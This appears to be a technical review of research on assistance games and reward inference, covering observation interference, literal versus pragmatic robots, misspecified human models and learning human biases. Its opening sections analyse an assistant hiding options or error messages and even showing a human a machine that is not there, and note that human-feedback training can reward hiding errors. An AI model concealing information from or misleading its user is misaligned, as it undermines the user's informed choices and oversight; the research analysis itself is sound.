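In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked and scores 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show when it has failed. Emmons and colleagues contrast this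 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can reward a system for hiding error messages because people rate its work more highly when they don't see them.

An assistant that shares the human's objective may still gain by showing her less. Emmons and colleagues define "observation interference" as taking an action when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling information, without knowing anything else about the state.

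### A human who plays optimally

Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Five are available, but only two work with her other software. The assistant knows which two but can't tell her, though it can remove versions from the list. If she picks at random, she succeeds 40 per cent of the time with the full list and every time if the assistant removes the three that don't work.

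Removing versions from the list the human sees counts as interference if each action is considered separately, because a shortened list contains less information than a full one. But if she knows the assistant's rule for removing versions, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference when the human interprets observations in light of the assistant's whole policy. They also prove that the assistant never needs to interfere, in either sense, if it has no private information and the human plays optimally. If it can send her messages freely, it never needs to interfere at the level of single actions. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

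The argument depends on her knowing the assistant's policy. If she does, she can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant hides things from her, which is why Emmons and colleagues call the hiding interference rather than deception. If she takes the list at face value, she will still install a compatible version, but she will wrongly believe that the other three don't exist.

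### A human who looks only at the immediate reward

A short-sighted human picks whatever is best for her now and never accepts a worse option to inform the assistant. In the second example, she chooses between two computers for a job. She has a strong preference between machines built around graphics processors (GPUs) and those built around ordinary processors (CPUs), and a weak preference between two brands of CPU. The assistant knows neither preference and will later choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

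Suppose both machines available now are CPU machines of different brands. Getting her favourite brand is worth 1 point, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If the assistant shows her the machines as they are, she picks her favourite brand and gets 1 point, but the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. It has to guess later, so the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She can no longer choose by brand, so she gets 0.5 points on average now, but the assistant gets the later choice right, for an expected total of 10.5.

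An honest pair could also earn 10.5 if she picked the first machine to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". As with the buttons, this code works only if they have agreed on it in advance. It also requires her to ignore the brand she prefers. The assistant has no need to mislead her if she can tell it what she likes, but asking before every decision would be tedious, and Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant with many decisions to make. This is the hardest of their examples to defend as help, because the assistant shows her a machine that isn't there.

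### A human who makes Boltzmann errors

The third reason to interfere comes from the human's noisy choices, and it applies even if she could see everything the assistant knows. In one example, she has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is always worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which reveals both values, or a short summary, which reveals only which option is better.

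If she reads the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 on average. At β = 1 she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−4) ≈ 0.982, so her expected score is 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93. If she reads the full page, she knows the exact stakes. When the better option is worth 7, she almost never misses it. When it is worth 1, she picks it only 73 per cent of the time. Her expected score is

½ × 1 × 0.731 + ½ × 7 × 0.999 ≈ 3.86.

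The assistant should therefore show her the summary. This helps because a Boltzmann human is careless when she knows little is at stake, and the summary keeps her from finding that out. Emmons and colleagues explain the result intuitively by saying that people are more likely to misread a long page, but the calculation does not include length.

| β | Expected score with the full page | Expected score with the summary |
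|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Infinite | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The gain from withholding the full page is never large in this example, and it becomes a loss when β is below about 0.77. A very noisy human needs to know when 7 points are at stake so that she takes more care. An assistant that assumed β = 1 when the true value was 0.5 would withhold the page and lower her score. Emmons and colleagues prove that some game with this kind of incentive exists for every positive β, but the assistant must know which game it is in.

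They also simulated a shopping task to see how the incentive changes with the human's reliability. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product and makes a Boltzmann choice based on it. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide any of the products, which stops her from choosing them.

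When the human chose almost at random and the assistant could see two of the hidden qualities, it did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. The average score works out to 1.00 for a random choice and about 1.21 for the assistant's choice. A perfectly reliable human who sees all five products averages about 1.33 without help, so an assistant that took over her choice would make her worse off. For humans in between, the best assistant hid some products to pass on what it knew but left enough for her to use what she knew. The best number of products to hide rose with the number of hidden qualities the assistant could see. When it could see none, every product it hid lowered the average score.

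## What happens when the robot misjudges whether the human is teaching

A robot can share the human's conventions and see everything she sees but still misjudge whether she is teaching. In the grass example, when the human keeps to the pavement, a literal robot infers too little if she is teaching, and a pragmatic robot infers too much if she isn't. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse and proved that it is the same one in every common-payoff game.

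### Four pairs in order

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share, which can be either the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. H_L and R_L are the literal human and robot, H_P is the pedagogic human and R_P is the pragmatic robot. The ranking is

U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P).

The proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot can't do better with her.
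2. The pedagogic human adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is by definition the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

Steps 1 and 3 assume that each robot responds perfectly to the human it expects. Step 2 assumes much less about the human, who can be noisy or biased as long as her attempt to teach leaves the pair no worse off than if she hadn't tried.

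Step 2 also assumes that the human is teaching a literal robot. In Fisac and colleagues' equilibrium, she chooses her signals for a pragmatic robot, so the ranking does not necessarily apply to her. If she gives up 0.1 points to send a signal that a literal robot ignores, the pair would have done better had she not sent it.

The earlier one-turn kitchen example happens to fit the ranking anyway. The robot initially assigns soup a probability of 0.2, β is 5, and the teaching cook uses the strategy from the good equilibrium. The table shows how often each pairing of cook and robot makes the right dish.

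| Cook | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 80% | 99% |
| Not teaching | 80% | 60% |

The 60 per cent arises because a salad cook who isn't teaching waits half the time, and the pragmatic robot then makes soup.

### Choosing a robot without knowing the human

The pragmatic robot belongs to both the best pair and the worst pair. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice. It is safer for a designer who cares only about the worst case, because the literal robot earns at least U(H_L, R_L) with either human, while the pragmatic robot may earn only U(H_L, R_P).

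A designer who cares about the average also needs to know how large the gaps are. Suppose the four payoffs, in ranked order, are 1, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 if the human is teaching and loses 0.05 if she isn't. If she teaches with probability q, it does better on average when 0.4q > 0.05(1 − q), which means whenever q is above 1/9. With payoffs of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the order is the same, but now q has to be above 8/9. In general, the threshold is

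q* = L / (G + L),

where G is what the pragmatic robot gains with a human who teaches and L is what it loses with one who doesn't. In the kitchen G and L are almost equal, so q* is about 51 per cent.

The robot might also learn over several meals whether the cook is teaching. Suppose it starts with a probability of 10 per cent that she is, and finds out after each meal which dish she wanted. A cook who wants salad adds spinach 99.3 per cent of the time if she is teaching and half the time if she isn't. Each time a salad cook adds spinach, the odds that she is teaching therefore almost double. After four such meals the probability is 63 per cent, which is enough for the robot to switch to the pragmatic interpretation.

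*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says Milli and Dragan showed that a robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching always does worse than one that wrongly assumes the human is not. Their result shows only that it never does better. The comparison also changes the human, who is teaching in the second case but not in the first, and a designer can usually choose only the robot. In the kitchen example with a starting probability of 0.4 on soup, both robots make the same choices, so the gap between 99 and 70 per cent comes entirely from the difference in the cook's behaviour.

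### A test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on real people's paths from the coloured-grid experiment by Ho and colleagues. One group in that experiment only did the task, while the other also showed a partner which colours were safe. Each robot started with equal probabilities on the eight possible reward functions, updated them after every step and guessed the most likely one at the end. The robots' models of the human used parameters that Ho and colleagues had chosen in a 2018 follow-up to best match people's paths.

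From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. the literal robot with people asked to teach
2. the pragmatic robot with people asked to teach
3. the literal robot with people just doing the task
4. the pragmatic robot with people just doing the task.

The difference between the first and last pairs was significant, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the pragmatic robot will do best with people who teach, but the literal robot did slightly better with them. That difference was not significant, so the test is weak evidence that the literal robot is better with teachers. It is stronger evidence that the pragmatic robot's advantage is much smaller than the model implies. When simulated teachers behaved exactly as the model predicts, the pragmatic robot was right nearly every time and beat the literal robot.

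The participants thought they were teaching another person and might have taught a robot differently. The test also counts every wrong guess equally, even one that would not have changed the robot's route, so it measures accuracy rather than the reward a robot would have earned for its user.

### People who teach some of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people asked to teach were not really teaching, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task better, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach better.

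They then simulated two kinds of mixture. In one, 70 per cent of the demonstrations came from the pedagogic model and the rest from the literal one. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

In the other, each person switched between the two models from one action to the next, following the pedagogic one with probability α:

H_M(a | s, r) = αH_P(a | s, r) + (1 − α)H_L(a | s, r).

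An α of 0.5 best fitted the whole group, and the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time with people simulated using that value. When Milli and Dragan instead gave each simulated person the α that fitted one real participant, the robot's accuracy again dropped to 90 per cent. The individual estimates tended to cluster into two groups, so the average described few people well.

Mixtures of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's paths far better than either model alone, even when α was 0.01 or 0.99. This is probably because a pure model can assign almost no probability to something a person actually does. One such action is enough to give the pure model a very low score for the whole path. For example, if the pedagogic model gives an action a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it 0.3, a mixture with α = 0.99 gives it about 0.003, or 3,000 times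 the pedagogic model's probability.

But mixing explains only part of the result. In the simulations, the pragmatic robot still beat the literal robot after losing ten percentage points, but with real people it did not. Real teachers must depart from the pedagogic model in some further way that harms the pragmatic robot more, and Milli and Dragan do not know what it is. They also gave the pragmatic robot the mixture as its model of the human, which made it better at predicting what people would do but no better at inferring the reward function.

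### A better predictor can be worse at inference

That result seems odd, because a robot that knows more about how people behave should be better at working out what they want. Milli and Dragan give a small counterexample. In a kitchen version of it, the robot has records of nine cooks. Of the three who wanted soup, two put a pot on the stove and one fetched bread. Of the six who wanted salad, two fetched bread and four fetched spinach. Two models make different predictions about what salad cooks do.

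| Cook and model | Pot | Bread | Spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup cook, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Salad cook, accurate model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Salad cook, distorted model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly. A model's score as a predictor is the product of the probabilities it gives to what the nine cooks did. The accurate model scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, which is four times the distorted model's score of (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

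The same models can be scored on inference by multiplying the probabilities that the robot gives to each cook's real goal after seeing her action. The robot starts out considering soup and salad equally likely. Fetching a pot or spinach reveals the goal under either model, so only the three cooks who fetched bread affect the score. Under the accurate model, bread is equally likely for both dishes, so the robot gives each of these cooks' goals a probability of 1/2, and the score is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under the distorted model, the robot gives salad a probability of 2/3 after seeing bread. Two of the three cooks wanted salad, so the score is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than the accurate model's score even though the distorted model is the worse predictor.

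The paper prints the distorted model's score as (1/3)(2/3)³, or about 0.099, which would make the accurate model better at both tasks and contradict the claim. The printed expression has one factor of 2/3 too many, since only two salad cooks fetched bread. The correct score is (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148, and the claim holds with that value.

The distorted model does better because two errors cancel out. The robot assumes soup and salad are equally common, but the records contain twice as many salad cooks as soup cooks. The distorted model overstates how often salad cooks fetch bread, which happens to make up for this. If the robot started with the correct odds of one soup cook to two salad cooks, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the distorted one 0.128.

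Even without a lucky error, a model that predicts behaviour poorly can still infer the objective well, because some mistakes affect only prediction. Suppose a model is wrong about which hand cooks use to pick things up, but makes the same error whatever dish they want. Its predictions are less accurate, but the error cancels in Bayes' rule and doesn't affect inference about the dish. Inference depends on how behaviour differs between objectives, so a model that fits behaviour well overall can still lead to poor inferences if it gets those differences wrong.

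### How much a small error can matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful about improving the robot's model of the human. They first show that in any task with continuous actions, even a model that is almost exactly right can lead the robot to a badly wrong estimate of the human's objective. But this happens only if the human departs from the model at precisely the actions the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

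They then prove that the damage is limited if the probabilities of the human's actions depend on her objective in a well-behaved way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for chocolate increases, someone who has started to prefer it to vanilla never switches back. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

θ̃ is the robot's estimate, θ* is the true objective, and D measures how far the model's predictions are from the human's behaviour, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when her choices depend more sharply on her objective. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the estimate.

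Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's position from such flights. Its inferences became increasingly accurate as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these people.

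This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan. The theorem limits how large the error can be, but a better model can lower this limit without reducing the error itself. In the Lunar Lander test, the model also moved straight towards the players' recorded behaviour, whereas Milli and Dragan compared models that were each wrong in a different way. The players were not trying to teach anyone, so the test does not cover the choice between literal and pragmatic robots.

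### Simulated cooks who surprise the robot

A year before Milli and Dragan's paper, Malik and colleagues tested mismatched human-robot pairs in their kitchen task, which had three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated human was either pedagogic or literal, and either made no mistakes or chose actions according to a Boltzmann model. The robot assumed it was working with one of these four types of human, and the assumption was often wrong. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

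| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects Boltzmann choice | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects Boltzmann choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Literal, Boltzmann | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

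Averaged over the robots, human-robot pairs with a pedagogic human succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even when she made mistakes. Pairs with a literal human succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40 per cent if she did. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider test of ten models of human choice. The models ranged from perfectly rational to noisy, and half included a bias towards waiting.

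They conclude that teaching makes the pair more resilient to human error. The figures support this, but they show that the human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's assumptions about it. Averaged over the four humans, both pragmatic robots succeeded 77 per cent of the time, and the literal robot that expected no mistakes succeeded 76 per cent of the time. This is probably because the ingredients rule out recipes, so a robot can benefit from a well-chosen ingredient without knowing that the human chose it to teach.

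Only the literal robot that expected Boltzmann choice did noticeably worse than the others, averaging 66 per cent. It may have dismissed informative actions as mistakes. It was the best of the four, though, with the literal human who did make mistakes, as step 3 of the ranking requires. Suppose the designer knows that the human follows Boltzmann choice but not whether she teaches. Of the two robots that expect such a human, the pragmatic one does 22 points better than the literal one if she teaches and 7.5 points worse if she doesn't, so it is better on average if she teaches more than about 26 per cent of the time.

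That estimate is rough because chance affected the results. With the literal human who made no mistakes, a pragmatic robot scored 74 per cent and the matching literal robot scored 70 per cent, even though the literal robot is the best response to that human and cannot really be worse. A four-point difference in this table is therefore little evidence that one robot is better than another.

### A pilot with twelve people

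Malik and colleagues also had twelve people cook with a virtual robot. Each person played eight two-turn games, four with a pragmatic robot and four with a literal one. The games had two to five possible recipes. Participants knew that one robot was a "student" that expected them to teach, and that the other was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

Across all games, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was significantly better with five recipes, but there was no detectable difference with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, nine found it easier to work with, and participants rated it higher for fluency, trust and capability.

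This study is the best direct evidence that real people can benefit from a pragmatic robot, but the evidence is limited. The result for five recipes comes from one game per person with each robot. Most participants were young men with technical backgrounds, and the label "student" may have affected how they rated the robot. Although the appendix calls the evidence strong, the main paper describes the study as "very preliminary".

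Because participants knew which robot expected teaching, the pilot also avoided the situation that worries Milli and Dragan, where the robot expects teaching and the human doesn't provide it. Many participants said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If the others did the same, the pilot mostly compared how the two robots performed when people were teaching. The pragmatic robot did better, at least in the hardest game, whereas it had no advantage in the coloured grid. The cooks had only two turns, so they had less opportunity to depart from the model than people moving around the grid.

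### More control for the human

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They argue that it responds more to the human's actions "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives her more control over the outcome. They did not simulate a human who isn't teaching, but their block-building task is simple enough to work out what would happen.

Let b be the probability the robot initially assigns to the human wanting shape A. When b is below 1/3, a literal robot that always takes its preferred action ends up with shape B, while the pragmatic robot leaves the deciding block to the human. With the pragmatic robot, a literal human who wants A still gets it, but one who wants B places her block at random and gets B only half the time.

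The average scores, out of a maximum of 2, are 2(1 − b) for the literal robot with either human, 1 + b for the pragmatic robot with a literal human, and 2 for the pragmatic robot with a perfectly rational teacher.

| Starting probability of A | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, teacher | Chance of teaching above which the pragmatic robot is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
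| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 | 14% |

The claim is right about control, but it does not mean that the pragmatic robot does better with every human. When shape A is rare, the literal robot fails only the few people who want A, while the pragmatic robot fails half of the many literal humans who want B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also expect pragmatic reasoning to reduce the overconfidence of literal robots. But it can increase overconfidence when the human isn't teaching. If b is 0.2 and a literal human puts her block on the side, there is a 1/3 chance that she wants A. The literal robot infers this probability correctly, but a pragmatic robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher is certain that she wants A.

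The human's control over the outcome matters more if the pair build together often. Someone who wants B and gets A from the pragmatic robot can put her block on top next time, and she will get B every time from then on. If she wants A from the literal robot, no change in her behaviour will get it, because of the ceiling on that robot's inference. The argument for the pragmatic robot is therefore stronger for a household assistant than for a machine that each person uses once.

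### Helping people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human teach instead, by building robots that are easier to teach. In their test, people asked to teach got better results than people who just did the task, whichever robot interpreted their paths. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, having the human teach also helped much more than having the robot expect it.

Several newer studies examine how people teach robots but do not settle which robot is better. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), participants watched recordings of a cleaning robot and an assistive robot learning their tasks and answered questions as if they were the teacher, but could not intervene. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people gave a robot arm the ten demonstrations they thought would help it most, once before and once after the robot guided their teaching,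 and then taught it a new task.

*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that novices who received guidance gave robots better demonstrations of movement skills, and that the improvement lasted and carried over to other skills. Most people without guidance kept changing the direction of the movements they showed but not their size, so their attempts to improve had little effect. A pragmatic robot that expected well-chosen demonstrations would probably have misread these people, because they were trying to teach but doing it badly.

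## Telling the human's values apart from the human's mistakes

A household robot doesn't know what its user wants, so it has to infer both her objective and her mistakes from the same behaviour. Researchers who ask a novice to teach a particular skill already know the objective, so they can see when she teaches it badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But if a robot assumed that she overvalues immediate pleasure, it might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

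### Mild preferences and careless choices

Even if the human follows Boltzmann choice, the robot can learn only the product of β and the difference in reward from her behaviour. A cook with β = 2 who values soup one unit more than salad chooses soup 88 per cent of the time, and so does a less careful cook with β = 1 who values it two units more. The robot can't tell these cooks apart, however many meals it watches.

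The robot often doesn't need to tell the two cooks apart, because both want soup and doubling every reward never changes which action is best. The difference matters when the robot weighs a cook's reward against something that her observed choices didn't involve. If making soup uses electricity worth 1.5 units, the robot should make it for a cook who gains two units but not for one who gains one. The problem disappears if the robot has also seen her choose between soup and saving electricity, because the same β applies to both and the robot can compare them directly.

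The scale also matters when β varies. Suppose two people share a robot. One has β = 2 and prefers soup by one unit, while the other has β = 1 and prefers salad by one unit. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both will conclude that the soup lover's preference is twice as strong, and make soup. Similarly, if one person thinks hard about dinner but picks her breakfast half asleep, the robot would overestimate how much dinner matters to her compared with breakfast.

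### Opposite values, identical behaviour

The ambiguity is far worse if the robot makes no assumption about how the human decides. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her biases and limits. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

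Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the given policy. The proof also assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Three extreme explanations fit a cook who always makes soup.

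| Explanation | How she chooses | What she values | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | help with the soup |
| Fully anti-rational | takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | prevent the soup |
| Indifferent | does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | nothing in particular |

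More realistic explanations have opposites too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. The robot can't tell an explanation from its opposite by watching the human for longer, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation. More observation does help with ordinary ambiguity, as when a cook chops tomatoes and the robot waits to see whether she adds spinach.

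The possible loss is large. Suppose one dish is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot doesn't know which is which. If it always makes the wrong one, it loses 2 units compared with making the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever policy a robot follows, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

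### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

1. Any correct explanation yields the policy, because a program can apply the planner to the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.
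2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three explanations in the table.
3. All three are therefore close to the shortest explanation possible.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds only a few instructions to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Limiting the program's running time doesn't solve this either.

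Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A sensible explanation therefore includes judgements that don't come from the behaviour. The claim about complexity is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, and the argument about opposites doesn't depend on it.

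Both arguments depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. But designing that language would require already knowing that explanation.

### Assumptions that people share

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people could not have learned them from observation alone.

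Assistance games already assume that the human tends to choose what is good for her, because they model her as Boltzmann-rational with a positive β. With β = −2 and the opposite objective, she would make the same choices as with β = 2 and the original objective. The robot's designer rules out negative values of β before any data arrive, based on a judgement about people.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The steps of her reasoning would distinguish these explanations if they showed whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.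 But interpreting those steps requires knowing which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that takes assumptions too.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot can learn the planner from data under a few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, so they also assumed either that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that she plans almost perfectly.

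The experiment used twelve simulated demonstrators on grids of 14 by 14 squares. In each grid, seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six demonstrators made no random errors. Of these, one planned perfectly, one looked only a few steps ahead, two overvalued nearby rewards, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. The other six planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise. The robot represented the planner as a neural network, which it adjusted to reproduce the demonstrator's moves, and then adjusted its guess about the rewards in the same way.

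The table shows how much of the maximum reward the robot would earn by planning for the reward function it inferred.

| Robot's model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
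| Network, learns from a near-perfect starting point | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns with neither aid | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The robot that learned with neither aid shows the ambiguity in practice. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, even though it predicted demonstrators' moves on new grids better than the other networks did. It predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started from near-perfect planning.

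Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact calculation. This holds for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation did well even when it ignored their biases. With noisy demonstrators, it did far worse than the networks that learned the planner, so in this test getting the noise wrong did more damage than getting the bias wrong.

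Researchers can realistically use some tasks where they already know what people want. In 2025, for example, Laidlaw and colleagues knew which house each recorded player was trying to build. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues call it strong because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Biases that give more away

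A robot that knows a person's bias can correct for it, and may learn more from her than from someone perfectly rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show this with a simulated driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The robot had to work out which of four possible weights she placed on maintaining her speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the robot gave the true weight a probability of about 0.25, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. After watching her, the robot typically gave the true weight a probability of about 0.50.

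They also prove that Boltzmann choice can reveal everything about an objective when rational choice reveals nothing. Suppose one option is worth θ, some positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational human always takes the better option, so her choices say nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann human takes it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βθ)),

which is different for every θ. A robot that knows this probability and β can calculate θ exactly.

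If β is unknown, the scale problem returns, and the robot learns only the product βθ. Estimating the probability can also take a long time. At β = 1, a human takes the worse option about once in 149 choices if θ is 5 and once in 404 if θ is 6, so the robot would have to watch hundreds of choices to tell the two values of θ apart.

Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of imperfect planning in 20 small random worlds. Given enough data, the robot learned more from seven of them, each at its best strength, than from a rational human. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference worse. The rational human was also literal, meaning it did not choose its actions to teach the robot. A pedagogic human could teach the robot more without any bias.

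The benefits depend on how well the robot models the human's bias. When the robot treated biased humans as Boltzmann choosers, it could end up with a worse estimate than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. But an approximate model was often better than the Boltzmann assumption, even if it had the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. The robot also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The study had no human participants, partly because checking the robot's inferences against a real person's reward function would require already having a reliable way to measure that function.

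### How errors in the model spread

The proof by Hong and colleagues that a tiny error in the model of the human can ruin the inference relies on very odd behaviour. Suppose a cook can add any amount of salt from 0 to 1, and the robot sees her add 0.9. It concludes that she likes salt, but she might dislike it and have a peculiar habit of adding almost exactly 0.9. A habit that covers a narrow enough range hardly affects how well the robot's model matches her overall behaviour, yet it produces the one action the robot saw.

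For more ordinary biases, Hong and colleagues calculate how far the model can be from the behaviour, which in turn limits the error in the inferred objective. If the robot assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the human's is γ*, the average mismatch D satisfies

D ≤ 2|A|R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers people who misjudge how their actions affect the world. Both show that the limit shrinks steadily as the robot's model improves, but the limits themselves can be enormous. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the formula allows a D of 50. A model that bad would typically underestimate the probability of her actions by a factor of e⁵⁰.

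In their simulations, the actual error in the inferred reward grew much more slowly, less than proportionally with the mismatch. The simulations used small grids where 30 per cent of moves went astray. The result held both when the simulated human underestimated that risk and when it cared too little about later rewards.

These results look more hopeful than those of Chan, Critch and Dragan, but the two sets of results are compatible. A Boltzmann model has a large error when the person is strongly biased, and Hong and colleagues guarantee little when the error is large. They also assume that the data would identify the objective if the model were right, so their results don't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

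### A human who is still finding out

All these methods assume that the human knows what she wants, as the definition of an assistance game requires. But someone trying out a new desk layout may not know whether she likes it until she has used it for a while. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards she doesn't know. In each round of the paper's version, the human requests an arm, and the robot sees her request but may choose a different one. The human then sees the reward, but the robot never does.

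Suppose the arms are two teas. She knows that the ordinary one is pleasant half the time. The new one is pleasant 80 per cent of the time. If she also knows that the new tea is better and asks for it nine times in ten, the robot can serve whichever tea she has requested most. It will sometimes serve the wrong tea early on, but by the paper's formula the total expected loss is at most 0.75 of a pleasant cup, however long they continue.

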